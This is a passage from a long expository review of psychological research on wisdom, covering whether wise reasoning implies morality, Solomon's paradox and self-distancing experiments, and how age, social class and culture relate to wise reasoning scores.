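Nadia and Ruth own a bakery together, and Nadia wants to buy Ruth's half. Unlike Ruth, Nadia has heard that a railway station will open across the street and will probably double the shop's value. Nadia realizes she doesn't know how badly Ruth needs money, so she finds out from Ruth's brother. She considers how the bakery must look to Ruth, who has been exhausted since her husband died, and guesses that Ruth would take a low price for a quick sale. To make the offer seem fair, she adds a small share of next year's profits. Ruth accepts gratefully and moves abroad, where she will never hear about the station.

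Nadia recognized the limits of her knowledge, expected things to change, considered Ruth's point of view and found terms that both women accepted. She could truthfully agree with most statements on a wise reasoning questionnaire. If she took Grossmann's task, she would probably write perceptively about a stranger's conflict, since she would have nothing to gain by doing otherwise. Her responses to Ardelt's statements about compassion might reveal that she lacks it, but only if she answered honestly.

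A defender of the wise reasoning measures could object that Nadia did not really look for a compromise, because she knew Ruth had an interest in getting a fair price and ignored it. The objection is reasonable, but Nadia made no mistake about the facts or about Ruth. She went wrong by giving Ruth's interests too little weight, and a rater who marks her down for this is judging her values.

Another reply is that a clever egoist who thinks far enough ahead will behave well, since cheats lose friends and customers. Grossmann (2021) suggests in *2021 International Wisdom Summit Survey* that some scholars may have had such a person in mind when they said that wisdom is sufficient for morality. But self-interest gives Nadia no reason to be fair, because Ruth will never find out.

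Whether Nadia is wise therefore depends on the definition. Under the common wisdom model, which requires moral aspirations, she is merely cunning. Wise people have good aims by that definition, but researchers could still ask whether good aims and good reasoning together lead to better behavior than good aims alone.

If wisdom is only a way of reasoning, Nadia is wise, and we can use evidence to find out whether wise people are good. On the evidence so far, they are slightly more generous on average. With the correlation of .08 for donations, about 47% of people in the wiser half would be in the less generous half. Most of those people are presumably nothing like Nadia, but good reasoning doesn't guarantee generosity.

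Scholars disagree about which definition is right. Of the 135 who answered Grossmann's survey, almost half said that morality is necessary for wisdom, and about a sixth said that wisdom is sufficient for morality. Moral philosophers and wisdom researchers were especially likely to say that morality is necessary. The survey was only in English and was not designed to be representative, but it shows that when two researchers agree that wisdom goes with goodness, one may be stating a definition and the other a finding.

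Personality research suggests that people like Nadia could do well on performance measures of wisdom. Dong and colleagues found that agreeableness, which includes being kind and cooperative, correlated at .28 with self-reported wisdom but only .04 with performance measures. Agreeableness is an imperfect guide to morality, since an employee who reports her boss for fraud may not be very agreeable. Narcissism would be a better test, but the few available studies are too small to show whether narcissists score lower.

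A better test would give people who reason well a chance to profit secretly from understanding someone else's weakness. The donation experiment could not do this, because participants could keep the money without understanding anybody. The public goods game comes closer, since a player who correctly predicts that the others will contribute can keep $10 and still take a quarter of the pot. But the other players are usually strangers with no particular weakness to exploit.

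A later analysis of the nine-country data, *Wisdom to give*, may help explain how someone can reason like Nadia and still behave badly. The link between wise reasoning and helping others was strongest among people who had more income and education, and among those who felt that strangers were in some sense part of themselves. Richer people can afford to act on their good intentions. The result for strangers suggests that wise reasoning may increase helping most among people who already care about others, by showing them what their concern requires. The analysis was exploratory, so other researchers would need to confirm it. If they do, teaching Nadia to see Ruth's side better might only help her set a lower price.

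## Why people reason more wisely about others' conflicts than their own

People tend to reason more wisely about other people's conflicts than about their own. Psychologists call this Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who was famous for his advice but managed his own life badly. A person is equally intelligent in both cases, so something other than intelligence must cause the gap. Self-distancing, or thinking about one's own situation as an outside observer would, may reduce it. Later studies have found a much smaller gap than the first experiments did, and practice at self-distancing has produced only small gains.

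### The infidelity and betrayal experiments

*Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) reports three experiments with 693 people. In the first, 104 University of Michigan students in relationships imagined that a partner had confessed to having sex with a close friend. About half imagined that this had happened to them, and the others imagined that it had happened to their best friend.

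After thinking about how the relationship would develop, the students answered questions about the four features of wise reasoning. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated how important it was to have more information and to look for a compromise, and how much they had considered the other people involved. They also listed the ways things might turn out. Judges who did not know whose relationship a student had imagined counted these outcomes (about three on average). Grossmann and Kross combined the four results into one score.

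Students who thought about a friend scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a random person from the higher-scoring group beats a random person from the lower-scoring group is

Φ(d/√2)

where d is the gap in standard deviations and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. For a gap of 1.1, the chance is 78%.

The second experiment used the same story but added an instruction about perspective. Some students used "I" and "me" as much as possible and asked themselves, "Why am I feeling this way?" Others used their own name, so a student called Anna would ask, "Why is Anna feeling this way?" Students who imagined a friend's situation used either "I", as if they were the friend, or the friend's name. The third experiment repeated this online with 469 American adults and a story about betrayal involving friends or family.

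The table shows the published results converted to standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size. The gap is between people who thought about their own problem in the first person and everyone who thought about someone else's.

| Experiment | Gap between own and others' problems | Gain from using the third person for one's own | Gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (infidelity) | 1.1 | – | – |
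| 2 (infidelity) | .9 | .7 | .1 |
| 3 (betrayal) | .6 | .3 | .2 |

It is safer to say that self-distancing reduces the gap than to conclude, as Grossmann and Kross do, that it eliminates it. The gap that remained in their third experiment was close to statistical significance (p = .071). Their pooled estimate of the remaining gap was .15, with a 95% confidence interval from −.98 to 1.28, so the pooled data cannot rule out a remaining gap as large as the original one.

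It is also unclear whether distance helps only with one's own problems. In the third experiment, people who used the third person also scored higher on other people's problems, but in the second experiment they did not. Two small studies, *Stronger resting-state neural oscillations associated with wiser advising* and *Resting state default mode network is associated with wise advising*, compared advice given from second-person and third-person perspectives. People felt more distant from the problem when they took the third-person perspective, but their advice was no wiser.

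### What changes in the third person

Grossmann and Kross propose that people reason less wisely about their own conflicts because they see them from their own point of view and concentrate on their own feelings and what they stand to lose. An observer has less reason to do this and can more easily notice what other people want, what led to the conflict and how it might look in a year.

For example, Maria's oldest friend did not come to her father's funeral. In the first person, she might think:

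"I can't believe Hannah didn't come. I kept looking at the door. I've been there for her through everything, and the one time I needed her she sent flowers. I'm done with her."

In the third person, she might think:

"Maria is hurt because Hannah didn't come to the funeral. Maria had told everyone she wanted a small service, and Hannah may have thought that meant family only. Hannah has also avoided funerals since her brother died. Maria hasn't asked her why she stayed away. They've been friends for twenty years, and Maria may feel differently by the summer. She could call Hannah before she decides anything."

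Maria already knew all of these facts when she was thinking in the first person. Switching to the third person led her to consider Hannah's reasons, remember Hannah's brother, think about the summer and notice that she was guessing. But the switch does not guarantee any of this. She could also write "Maria can't believe Hannah didn't come" and stay just as angry.

### Job seekers and political partisans

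The idea that distance helps came from two earlier experiments reported in *Boosting wisdom* (Kross and Grossmann, 2012). In the first, 57 students and recent graduates who had failed to find work talked about how the recession would affect their careers. Some imagined events as if they were there, and others as if they were distant observers. Those who imagined being observers more often acknowledged the limits of their knowledge and expected things to change. The differences were about 0.7 standard deviations.

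In the second experiment, 54 students with strong political views discussed what would happen if their candidate lost the 2008 presidential election. Some spoke as Americans living in the United States, and others as if they were citizens of Iceland living in Iceland. The "Icelanders" scored about .9 of a standard deviation higher on the same two features. Afterward they held their political views less strongly, and 8 of the 25 signed up for a discussion group with members of both parties, compared with 3 of the 29 "Americans". The difference in sign-ups fell just short of statistical significance.

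Signing up is better evidence than a wise-sounding answer, because it commits people to talking with their opponents. But the instruction to imagine being an Icelander is a problem, because an Icelander would know less about American politics and have less at stake. Students who admitted uncertainty may just have been playing the part.

A later experiment on political issues found only limited evidence that people reason more wisely overall when they use their own names instead of "I". Grossmann, Sahdra and Ciarrochi (2016), in *A Heart and A Mind*, asked 150 Australian adults, most of them students, to talk about a national issue, such as school funding, in one of these two ways. Among people who used their names, wise reasoning had a correlation of .26 with heart rate variability (how much the time between heartbeats varies, which other researchers have linked to self-control). Among people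 who used "I", the correlation was close to zero. Using one's own name to gain distance may therefore help some people more than others.

### How large the gap is in later studies

*Do bystanders always see more than the players?* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2023) combined 20 samples from six studies. On average, people scored .32 of a standard deviation higher when they reasoned about someone else's conflict than when they reasoned about their own (confidence interval .21 to .42). With a gap of this size, a person considering someone else's conflict would outscore a person considering their own about 59% of the time.

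The gap was .61 in the five samples that answered questions like those from 2014, but only .23 in the 15 that filled in the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale. Lin and colleagues think outside judges may detect the gap better than self-ratings do. But four of the five samples with the larger gap came from Grossmann and Kross's own paper, so the .61 is hardly independent confirmation.

Samples of fewer than 100 people also showed a larger gap than bigger ones (.48 compared with .22). This pattern can be a sign of selective publication, which Lin and colleagues did not test for because they had so few studies. All six studies involved researchers from the University of Waterloo in Canada, where Grossmann works, or Nanjing Normal University in China, where Lin and colleagues work.

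One of the six studies included a preregistered test, which did not confirm the effect. In *The Wisdom in Virtue*, Huynh, Oakes and colleagues (2017) asked people to recall a real relationship that was going badly, either their own or a friend's, and rate how useful 19 wise strategies would be for dealing with it. Among 267 Canadian students, the average rating was 3.99 out of 5 for a friend's conflict and 3.70 for their own. In the preregistered study, 356 Americans rated both kinds of conflict, averaging 3.85 for a friend's and 3.79 for their own, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .099).

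Huynh and colleagues also tested whether the gap is smaller among people who pursue virtue, measured by their agreement with statements such as "I would like to contribute to others or the surrounding world". Among the students, those who agreed most strongly rated the strategies about equally useful for both kinds of conflict, while those who agreed less strongly rated them less useful for their own conflicts. The preregistered study showed a similar pattern. Huynh and colleagues originally reported it as significant, but a correction changed the p-value from .032 to .067.

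Caring about virtue may make people more willing to question their own side, but these results are weak evidence that it does. Most of the students agreed with the statements (averaging 4.4 out of 5), so even low scorers cared about virtue to some degree. Huynh and colleagues tried to strengthen people's motives by having them affirm their values, but this had no effect on their ratings.

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox*, used a similar method with 399 people online and found a clearer gap, with scores of 3.73 for friends' conflicts and 3.50 for people's own. Those who recalled their own conflicts reported slightly less positive emotion and less self-transcendence (a sense of being connected to something beyond oneself). Together these differences accounted for less than a third of the gap. The two groups reported about equal negative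 emotion, so anger and distress do not seem to explain the gap in recalled conflicts, although they may matter more in the middle of a quarrel.

If a lack of self-transcendence causes the problem, awe should help, because it makes people feel small compared with the world around them. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this in the last of the three studies in *Awe and Wise Reasoning*. They asked 321 Chinese adults to recall either something awe-inspiring, such as a magnificent landscape, or an ordinary activity. Those who recalled an ordinary activity scored about the same on friends' conflicts (4.02) as on their own (4.05). Awe raised scores for friends' conflicts to 4.16 but not for people's own, which were 3.97, so the gap appeared only in the awe group.

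In their first two studies, Cheng and colleagues found gaps of about 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations among Americans, close to what Lin and colleagues found with the same scale. About this size is probably the best estimate of the gap in people's ratings of recalled conflicts.

### Training with a diary

A single instruction may have little effect once the experiment is over. In *Training for Wisdom*, Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) tested whether keeping a diary could make distance a habit. In the first of two experiments, 149 Canadian adults, mostly students, wrote for four weeks about a social event from each day, such as an argument or a celebration. One group wrote in the third person, so a man named Chris would write "Chris thinks" and "Chris feels", while the control group wrote in the first person. Participants completed nine entries on average, because they did not have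 a suitable event every day.

Participants visited a laboratory a week before and a week after the diary period and wrote about a recent conflict or irritating encounter, with no instruction about pronouns. Raters who did not know each participant's group scored these texts from 1 to 5 on each of five themes, including humility and other people's perspectives. The third-person group's average score rose by 0.13 points, and the control group's rose by 0.02.

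The difference between these gains was statistically significant, but the groups' final scores did not differ significantly. The third-person group seems to have started slightly lower than the control group and finished slightly higher, so some of its gain could be due to chance. A group that happens to score low once will usually score higher the next time. Grossmann and colleagues also registered their predictions only after they began collecting data, though before they scored the texts.

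The second experiment is stronger evidence. It lasted a week, had 406 participants in the United States and Canada, and included a third group that received no instruction about pronouns. The researchers also registered it.

| Group | Average gain in wise reasoning |
|---|---|
| Third-person diary | .31 |
| First-person diary | .16 |
| Diary with no pronoun instruction | .13 |

This time the third-person group finished significantly ahead of both others. All three groups improved, perhaps because writing about one's day helps in itself or because they had taken the test before, so only about half of the third-person group's gain of .31 came from using the third person. The two control groups did about equally well, which suggests that the third person helps, not that being told to write "I" makes people reason worse than usual.

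The benefit was still small. The final difference corresponds to a correlation of about .08 between being in the third-person group and reasoning wisely. Someone from that group would outscore someone from a control group only about 55% of the time. A week of short exercises takes little effort, so even a small improvement could be worthwhile if it lasted. But the researchers retested people's reasoning only one day after the one-week diary ended and one week after the four-week diary ended.

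The explanation also has only partial support. In the first experiment, people who kept the third-person diary later used "we" and "us" more often relative to "I" and "me", which the researchers treated as a sign of a broader view. This change accounted for about 14% of the group's improvement.

### What the scores measure

People may have good reason to answer differently about a friend's relationship than about their own. In the infidelity experiment, students scored higher if they wanted more information and saw more possible outcomes. Someone who imagines being cheated on may already know that she would leave. She cannot be as sure what her friend would do, so she should want more information and see more possible outcomes. Part of the gap in scores between the two cases could therefore reflect a difference in what people know rather than a failure of humility.

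Xu and colleagues raise the same problem for recalled conflicts, because people usually know much more about their own quarrels than about their friends'. They think the invented stories avoid this problem by giving everyone the same few facts, but people still know their own partners and feelings better. This difference in knowledge doesn't explain why using the third person helps, since referring to yourself by name doesn't change what you know about your relationship.

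Participants may also skew the results by guessing what the researchers want. Someone told to think about a painful subject in the third person may conclude that she should sound calm and fair, and rate her own thinking accordingly. The diary experiments reduce this risk because the final test did not include this instruction and outside raters scored the texts. But participants who had spent days writing about themselves by name may still have guessed that the researchers were interested in detachment.

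Like other measures that reward compromise, these questions include moral assumptions. In the second infidelity experiment, people scored higher if they agreed that a person should generally put "the well-being of the relationship over their personal interests". A woman who decides to leave a man who slept with her friend would lose points, although that may be the best thing she could do.

Even the questions about humility did not always correlate with each other. Grossmann and Kross asked people how certain they were of their answers, which seems to test directly whether they knew they might be wrong. In the third experiment, this measure was either unrelated or negatively related to the other parts of wise reasoning, so they left it out of the score.

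### Whether distance leads to better decisions

Most of these experiments measured how people thought about a conflict, not what they did about it or how it turned out. People who rate compromise as useful for their own quarrels may still refuse to compromise during one.

There is some evidence of practical benefits. Grossmann and colleagues report that when participants in the four-week diary study answered further questions about their conflicts a month later, those who had written in the third person felt more positive toward the people close to them. Grossmann and Kross also cite a 2013 study by Eli Finkel and colleagues in which a brief exercise in rethinking conflicts helped couples preserve the quality of their marriages. Marital quality is a more useful outcome than a wisdom score, since a couple gain little from reasoning well if they grow to dislike each other. But a happier marriage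 does not show that either spouse made better decisions or treated people outside the marriage better.

Distance can also make people less generous. *Distanced self-talk increases rational self-interest* describes experiments with dictator games, in which people choose how much money to share. Talking to themselves in the third person made people act more in their own interest. The individual experiments were too small to detect the effect reliably, and dividing money with a stranger is different from settling a quarrel with a sister. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that stepping back from one's feelings always makes a person fairer.

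### What distance might lose

One objection to self-distancing is that it may lead people to ignore things that only they know. A woman whose partner has apologized for shouting at her may feel afraid of him before she can explain why. She may have heard the same apology five times, or recognized a tone that came before something worse. If she tries to think like a neutral observer, she may treat her fear as a bias and conclude that both of them should compromise, even though her immediate reaction would have been a better guide.

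A defender of self-distancing could answer that a woman who views her own relationship as an observer is still meant to use everything she knows, including the fact that she is afraid. Distance may even make the danger easier to see. She would probably tell her best friend to leave a partner who had apologized five times for the same behavior, yet she may keep finding excuses for her own partner. Thinking in the third person could therefore help or mislead her, depending on whether she treats her fear as evidence.

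Another objection is that people should not be neutral about everything. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he stops to ask whether morality permits him to favor her, Williams thought, he has "one thought too many". His wife might reasonably hope he would save her simply because she is his wife. A habit of viewing one's life from outside could weaken this kind of commitment even if it improved judgment in ordinary quarrels.

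People can see themselves from outside, however, without giving everyone's interests equal weight. A father named David who asks, "What should David do about his son?" still knows that he is the boy's father and has promised to look after him. He can notice that he is shouting because he is tired without becoming as detached as a stranger. In the dictator games, people who distanced themselves favored themselves more, which also suggests that distancing doesn't automatically make people impartial.

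The objection is stronger when distance makes people less certain of their convictions. In the election experiment, the students who spoke as Icelanders later endorsed their political views less strongly. That is an improvement if they had been too sure, but not if their views were right and well supported. Someone campaigning against torture may need to understand why officials defend it, but should not become less opposed to it just because an observer abroad would care less.

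For this reason, it may be best to think about a conflict from both perspectives. Maria can tell from her own hurt how much Hannah's friendship matters to her, and thinking about the conflict in the third person helps her remember that she has not heard Hannah's side. If she considered only her own feelings, she might end the friendship over a misunderstanding, but if she thought only as an observer, she might decide that friendships often fade and not bother to call.

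## How age, life experience and culture affect wise reasoning

A few weeks of practice at self-distancing makes people reason only slightly more wisely. The evidence is mixed on whether decades of living do more, by giving people far more quarrels and losses to learn from. Older people in one part of Michigan reasoned more wisely about social conflicts than younger people, but the two groups did not differ in Tokyo, and across 98 samples age was almost unrelated to wisdom. Wise reasoning also varies with social class and culture, which raises the question of whose idea of wisdom the tests measure.

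### Older Americans and social conflicts

The main evidence that wisdom comes with age is *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (2010), by Igor Grossmann and his colleagues. They wrote to randomly chosen households in Washtenaw County, Michigan, which includes the university city of Ann Arbor and the more working-class Ypsilanti. Grossmann's doctoral dissertation, *Getting Wisdom* (2012), describes what the participants did.

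In the first study, 233 people aged 25 to 93 read three invented newspaper articles about conflicts in countries they knew little about. One article described immigrants from Kyrgyzstan who wanted to keep their customs in Tajikistan, where many people wanted them to assimilate. An interviewer asked what would happen next and why. In the second study, 196 people discussed letters to an advice columnist about trouble between siblings, friends and spouses. Raters who did not know the participants' ages scored the answers from 1 to 3 on six aspects of wise reasoning, including considering several possible outcomes and expecting the conflict to be resolved.

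Older people scored higher on wise reasoning than young and middle-aged people in both studies, although they did worse on tests of fluid intelligence. The researchers showed their scoring scheme to professional counselors and wisdom researchers, who agreed that it described wise reasoning.

*Aging and Wisdom* (Grossmann, Karasawa and Izumi, 2012) compared 225 Americans from the same county with 186 people from the Tokyo area, all between 25 and 75. Most of the Americans seem to have been in the 2010 study too, so their results don't independently confirm its findings. The table shows how each measure correlated with age.

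| Correlation with age | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Wise reasoning about conflicts between groups | .53 | −.01 |
| Wise reasoning about personal conflicts | .24 | −.06 |
| Acquired knowledge | −.05 | −.03 |
| Speed at matching dots | −.45 | −.53 |
| Memory for digits | −.18 | −.37 |

A correlation of .53 is large. It means that someone in the older half of the American sample had about a 68% chance of being in the wiser half when reasoning about conflicts between groups. Allison (2012) reports in *Does Age Bring Wisdom?* that the typical American score rose from about 45 at age 25 to 55 at age 75, on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Older people also talked for longer, which tends to raise scores, but the researchers had already adjusted for that.

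However, older Americans were barely more likely to recognize the limits of their knowledge. The correlation with age was only .12 for conflicts between groups and .04 for personal conflicts, and either could be due to chance. Most of the age difference in wise reasoning came from other aspects, such as considering each side's perspective and looking for compromise.

### Why the pattern differed in Japan

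Young Japanese adults reasoned more wisely than young Americans about both personal conflicts and conflicts between groups. Among older people, the Japanese still did better on personal conflicts, though by a smaller margin, while the Americans did better on conflicts between groups.

Grossmann and colleagues suggest that Japanese children learn early to prevent conflicts. Americans, they suggest, learn to assert their own preferences, so they get into more conflicts and keep learning from them for longer. The researchers add that Japan is less diverse and has more rigid group boundaries, which may make conflicts between groups seem harder to solve and explain why older Japanese people did worse on them.

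These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. A direct test would compare people of the same age in the same country to see whether those who have been through more conflicts reason more wisely.

### Later studies and different measures

Dong and colleagues combined results on age and wisdom from 98 samples and found an average correlation of .04. This means someone in the older half of the population has about a 51% chance of being in the wiser half. The correlation was .11 for Grossmann's task (95% confidence interval .04 to .18), far below the .53 from Michigan. Within samples made up mostly of people over 60, wisdom fell slightly with age (−.11), but this result was only just statistically significant.

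Some later studies, including the experiments on Solomon's paradox, asked about different problems, such as betrayal by someone close. A 2015 review, also called *Aging and wisdom*, notes that younger and older Americans did equally well in the Solomon's paradox experiments. Older people may have an advantage with some conflicts but not others.

The pattern also depends on the measure. The table's correlations come from Dong and colleagues, and its descriptions come from *Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving* (Glück, Jäger and colleagues, 2024).

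| Measure | Correlation with age | Pattern over adult life |
|---|---|---|
| Grossmann's wise reasoning task | .11 | Rises |
| Berlin paradigm | −.02 | Rises until about 25, stays level until about 60, then falls |
| Situated Wise Reasoning Scale | −.05 | Lowest at about 45 |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | .05 | Highest between about 40 and 60 |
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | .07 | Highest in middle age |
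| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | .10 | Rises, including in old age |

Glück and colleagues attribute the differences to what each measure emphasizes. The Berlin paradigm asks people to think through a complicated problem from many angles, which requires fluid intelligence, so scores fall in old age. Compassion and feeling connected to others don't depend on quick thinking, and they tend to increase with age. Even within Ardelt's questionnaire, people over 60 report less desire to understand life in depth, while the oldest groups report the most compassion.

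Another explanation, from Grossmann, is that the Berlin studies mostly tested well-educated volunteers. If only unusually able young people or unusually healthy old people take part, the comparison may not hold for everyone else. He also argues that the Berlin problems, often a sentence long, give older people too little context to draw on their experience. The articles and letters he uses in his own studies are much longer.

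Whether older people are wiser is still unsettled. In *The Ontogenetic Course and Multicomponent Nature of Wise Reasoning*, Darboh (2023) combined 52 studies and found that older people were wiser, especially about life in general rather than about themselves. But the pattern reversed in a new sample of 344 adults, where older people described themselves as wiser but did about as well as younger people on the Berlin problems.

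### Age or generation

Nearly all of this research is cross-sectional, meaning that it compares people of different ages at one time. In a single survey,

age = year of the survey − year of birth

so everyone who is older was also born earlier. The survey cannot show whether a difference comes from getting older or from growing up at a different time.

Suppose that nobody's reasoning changes after age 25, but that people born in 1935, who grew up sharing bedrooms and party telephone lines, score 55 on a test of wise reasoning, while people born in 1980 score 45. A researcher who tested both groups in 2008 would find that the 73-year-olds outscored the 28-year-olds by 10 points, and might wrongly conclude that wisdom grows with age.

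Differences between generations can also hide growth with age. If people gain 10 points between 25 and 75, but today's 25-year-olds score 10 points higher than today's 75-year-olds did at that age, a survey will show no difference between the two groups. The flat line in Japan could therefore hide real growth.

Researchers can follow the same people as they age, which holds the year of birth constant, but the effects of aging are then hard to separate from those of events that everyone in the study lives through. If people became more humble between 2019 and 2021, the cause might be the pandemic rather than two years of aging. The best design follows several generations at once, so that researchers can compare people who reached the same age in different decades.

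Dong and colleagues point out that every study of age they combined was cross-sectional. Almost every theory describes wisdom as developing over time, but a systematic review by Grossmann, Smith and colleagues in *Wisdom in time* showed that many conclusions about its development rest on data from a single point in time.

### Learning from hard experience

If age matters little on average, that may be because people learn very different things from similar lives. Two men whose wives have left them might both spend a year thinking about it, but only one might become wiser. He asks himself what his evenings at the office were like for his wife, and behaves differently in his next marriage. The other goes over his wife's faults and decides never to trust anyone again.

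Glück and Bluck's MORE model of the resources people need to learn from difficult events predicts this kind of difference. Openness, reflectivity and the other resources affect which challenges people take on, how they cope with them and what they conclude afterward. Many people do not become wiser after a hard event, even though it gives them an opportunity to.

The model is difficult to test with its own interview, because raters score people's accounts of difficult events for the same resources that are supposed to produce wisdom. A reflective man might score high even if he had learned nothing from his divorce. A better test would measure people repeatedly after a difficult event to see whether they changed.

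*None the wiser* (Dorfman, Moscovitch and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 499 people four times in a year and did not find that adversity made them wiser. But how people reflected on adversity seemed to matter. PsyPost's *Longitudinal study examines the effects of adversity on wise reasoning* (2022) reports that taking a distanced view of social conflicts helped people sustain their wisdom over the year. This fits the MORE model's emphasis on reflection, although the finding is about sustaining wisdom rather than gaining it.

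The study has two weaknesses that one of its authors acknowledged to PsyPost. The researchers did not know how wise people had been beforehand, and a year may be too short for wisdom to grow. The first weakness is serious because a woman might have learned a great deal in the weeks between her husband leaving her and the first survey. If she stayed at that level all year, it would look as though she had learned nothing.

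An average can also hide growth in a few people, and the MORE model predicts growth only in a few. Still, the study is a more direct test than any comparison of old and young people, and it does not support the idea that suffering by itself makes people wise.

### Social class

People with more money and education usually do better on intelligence tests. Brienza and Grossmann (2017) argue in *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts* that these people reason less wisely about their personal conflicts.

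In an online survey, 2,145 Americans recalled a recent conflict with a friend or at work and filled in the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale. People with less education and income reported wiser reasoning. The researchers also compared states, measuring class by the status of people's jobs, their worries about money and the share without health insurance. States with a higher average class had lower average reasoning scores (a correlation of −.39). But correlations between state averages exaggerate how well class predicts one person's reasoning, and scores varied much more within states than between them.

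Among 730 participants who answered a question about relative status, those who had more status than the other person in the conflict reported less wise reasoning. They also tended to feel less close to the other person, which accounted for about 14% of the link between status and wise reasoning.

A second study used 199 people from the Michigan interviews, so it did not rely on how people described themselves. Those who had never been to college scored about .4 of a standard deviation higher than the rest on the advice-column letters, with a confidence interval from .01 to .82. Education made no significant difference to how people reasoned about conflicts in foreign countries.

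This second result is weaker than it looks. Brienza and Grossmann found it after adjusting for intelligence, including vocabulary and general understanding, on which people without college scored 1.4 standard deviations below those with postgraduate degrees. Without that adjustment, education had a small positive correlation (.16) with wise reasoning about personal conflicts in the 2012 paper, which seems to draw on the same interviews. The adjusted figure therefore compares graduates with people who never went to college but know as many words, and such people are unusual. The sample also included very few people without college (Grossmann lists 23 among the 196 who discussed the letters).

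The online survey doesn't have these problems, so the link with class may be real for the conflicts people describe from their own lives. Brienza and Grossmann explain the link by what people must do to get by. Someone who relies on a neighbor for a ride to work needs to avoid a long quarrel with her, so has to notice when she is annoyed and find terms they can both accept. A richer person who quarrels with the neighbor can take a taxi instead. On this account, people with less money get more practice at wise reasoning, but only with the conflicts they face. That would explain why class made no difference for disputes in foreign countries.

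A less flattering explanation is that people with little power have to give way. A waiter arguing with his manager about shifts will probably consider the manager's point of view and look for a compromise, because he could lose his job. He would score well on the questionnaire, but he may only be afraid. The result for relative status fits both explanations equally well. To tell them apart, researchers could check whether people with less money also reason more wisely when they have more power than the other person, for example with a younger brother who owes them money.

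### Which cultures reason more wisely

Comparisons between countries depend on how researchers define wise reasoning. In the Japanese study, one of the six aspects was expecting or valuing an end to the conflict. When discussing personal conflicts, Americans of all ages mentioned this more often than Japanese people did, although the Japanese scored higher overall. If the researchers had given this aspect more weight, the Japanese lead would have shrunk. Grossmann and colleagues suggest that an explicit focus on resolving conflicts may not be a universal part of wisdom.

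Questionnaire scores are also hard to compare across countries. In their work on awe, Cheng and colleagues found that Chinese participants averaged 4.02 on a wise reasoning questionnaire and Americans 3.67. But their checks only partly confirmed that the questionnaire worked the same way in both countries. If Chinese participants rate themselves a little higher than Americans for the same behavior, the averages will differ even if the two groups reason equally well.

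The Japanese study reduced this problem by using interviews. A rater from each country also scored translated answers from the other country, and they agreed 80% of the time. This shows that raters in both countries could apply the same rules in much the same way, though people in either country might have chosen different rules.

### What people in different countries call wise

*Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues, 2024) examined what people mean by wisdom. Participants in 16 groups compared ten people in pairs, including a scientist, a teacher, a doctor, a 12-year-old and themselves. They said which person in each pair would be more likely to show each of 19 characteristics when facing a hard choice with no clear answer. The characteristics included thinking logically, controlling emotions and caring about others'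 feelings. Participants then rated how wise each person was.

The researchers found two broad qualities in every region. The first, which they call reflective orientation, covers thinking before acting, thinking logically, controlling one's emotions and applying past experience. The second, socio-emotional awareness, covers caring about others' feelings, considering their perspectives and recognizing that one might be wrong.

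Participants' ratings of how wise someone was correlated more strongly with how reflective that person seemed (.47) than with how socially and emotionally aware they seemed (.23). When two people seemed equally reflective, participants tended to rate the more caring one as slightly less wise. For example, they considered the scientist and the teacher about equally reflective and the teacher more caring, but rated the scientist as wiser. Seeming aware of others raised wisdom ratings only for people who also seemed highly reflective.

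Rudnev and colleagues had expected larger differences between cultures. Participants everywhere agreed closely about which of the ten people were reflective, and somewhat less about which were socially and emotionally aware. However, the groups were convenience samples, so they may not represent their countries. The researchers also chose the 19 characteristics themselves, so they could have missed a quality that matters in only one culture.

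People in Morocco, India, Peru and Japan seem to picture a wise person much as Americans do, which counts against the simplest version of the objection that psychologists have mistaken a Western idea for wisdom itself. But the researchers' picture is somewhat different. Grossmann's measures give a great deal of weight to humility and considering other people's perspectives, which belong to the quality that participants treated as secondary. Views of wisdom may therefore differ more between psychologists and the public than between cultures.

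People can agree about who is wise and still be wrong. They may call doctors and scientists wise out of respect for their position, and a calm, logical person can be cruel.

### Whether compromise is a local norm

Grossmann's example answers to the article about Tajikistan show how the scoring works. A speaker who scored high for compromise suggested letting the immigrants keep their ways while encouraging them to assimilate, and bringing together customs the two cultures share. A speaker who scored low expected each group to keep its own customs, since people rarely change their way of life just because they have moved. The interviewer had asked only what would happen next and why. The second speaker may have made the better prediction, and may also have thought the immigrants were entitled to their customs.

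Suppose the article had described a town where officials wanted to keep immigrants' children out of the school and the parents wanted them admitted. A speaker who proposed admitting half of the children, or all of them two days a week, would gain points for suggesting a compromise. But both plans would deny children an education because of where their parents were born. The parents would be right to refuse, and an observer who saw merit on both sides would be wrong about the most important issue.

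Defenders of the measure can reasonably point to Grossmann and colleagues, who write that the reasoning matters more than whether the conflict ends, and that wisdom may sometimes lead people to endorse conflict, as when a leader pushes through an unpopular reform. A wise parent could also compromise over details, such as whether the children start in September or January, without compromising over whether they may attend. Compromise is also only one aspect of the score, so the parents could do well on the others.

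This answer fits the definition of wisdom better than it fits the scoring. A scale based on this answer would also give credit to people who considered a compromise and rejected it for a good reason. Raters would then have to decide which reasons were good, and those from different cultures might disagree. For example, someone brought up to put harmony first might think the parents should wait a year to keep the peace.

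Humility about facts is easier to defend as a general standard. The parents may not know whether the officials are prejudiced or worried about crowded classrooms, and they will argue more effectively if they find out. People in any culture do better when they notice what they do not know. But humility about what they deserve can harm people who have always been told that they deserve less. If the parents began to doubt that their children had as much right to the school as anyone else's, they might score higher for humility, and the officials would find it easier to turn them away.

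## What an idealized version of a person is supposed to be

The parents in the school dispute might make different demands if they knew why the officials wanted to keep their children out. People often choose badly because they lack information or decide in a hurry, so what they would want with more information and time may be a better guide than what they want now. Idealization means replacing a person's present wishes with those of an improved version of that person. Philosophers disagree about which changes count as improvements, and about why the actual person should care what the improved one wants.

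### Why anyone would idealize

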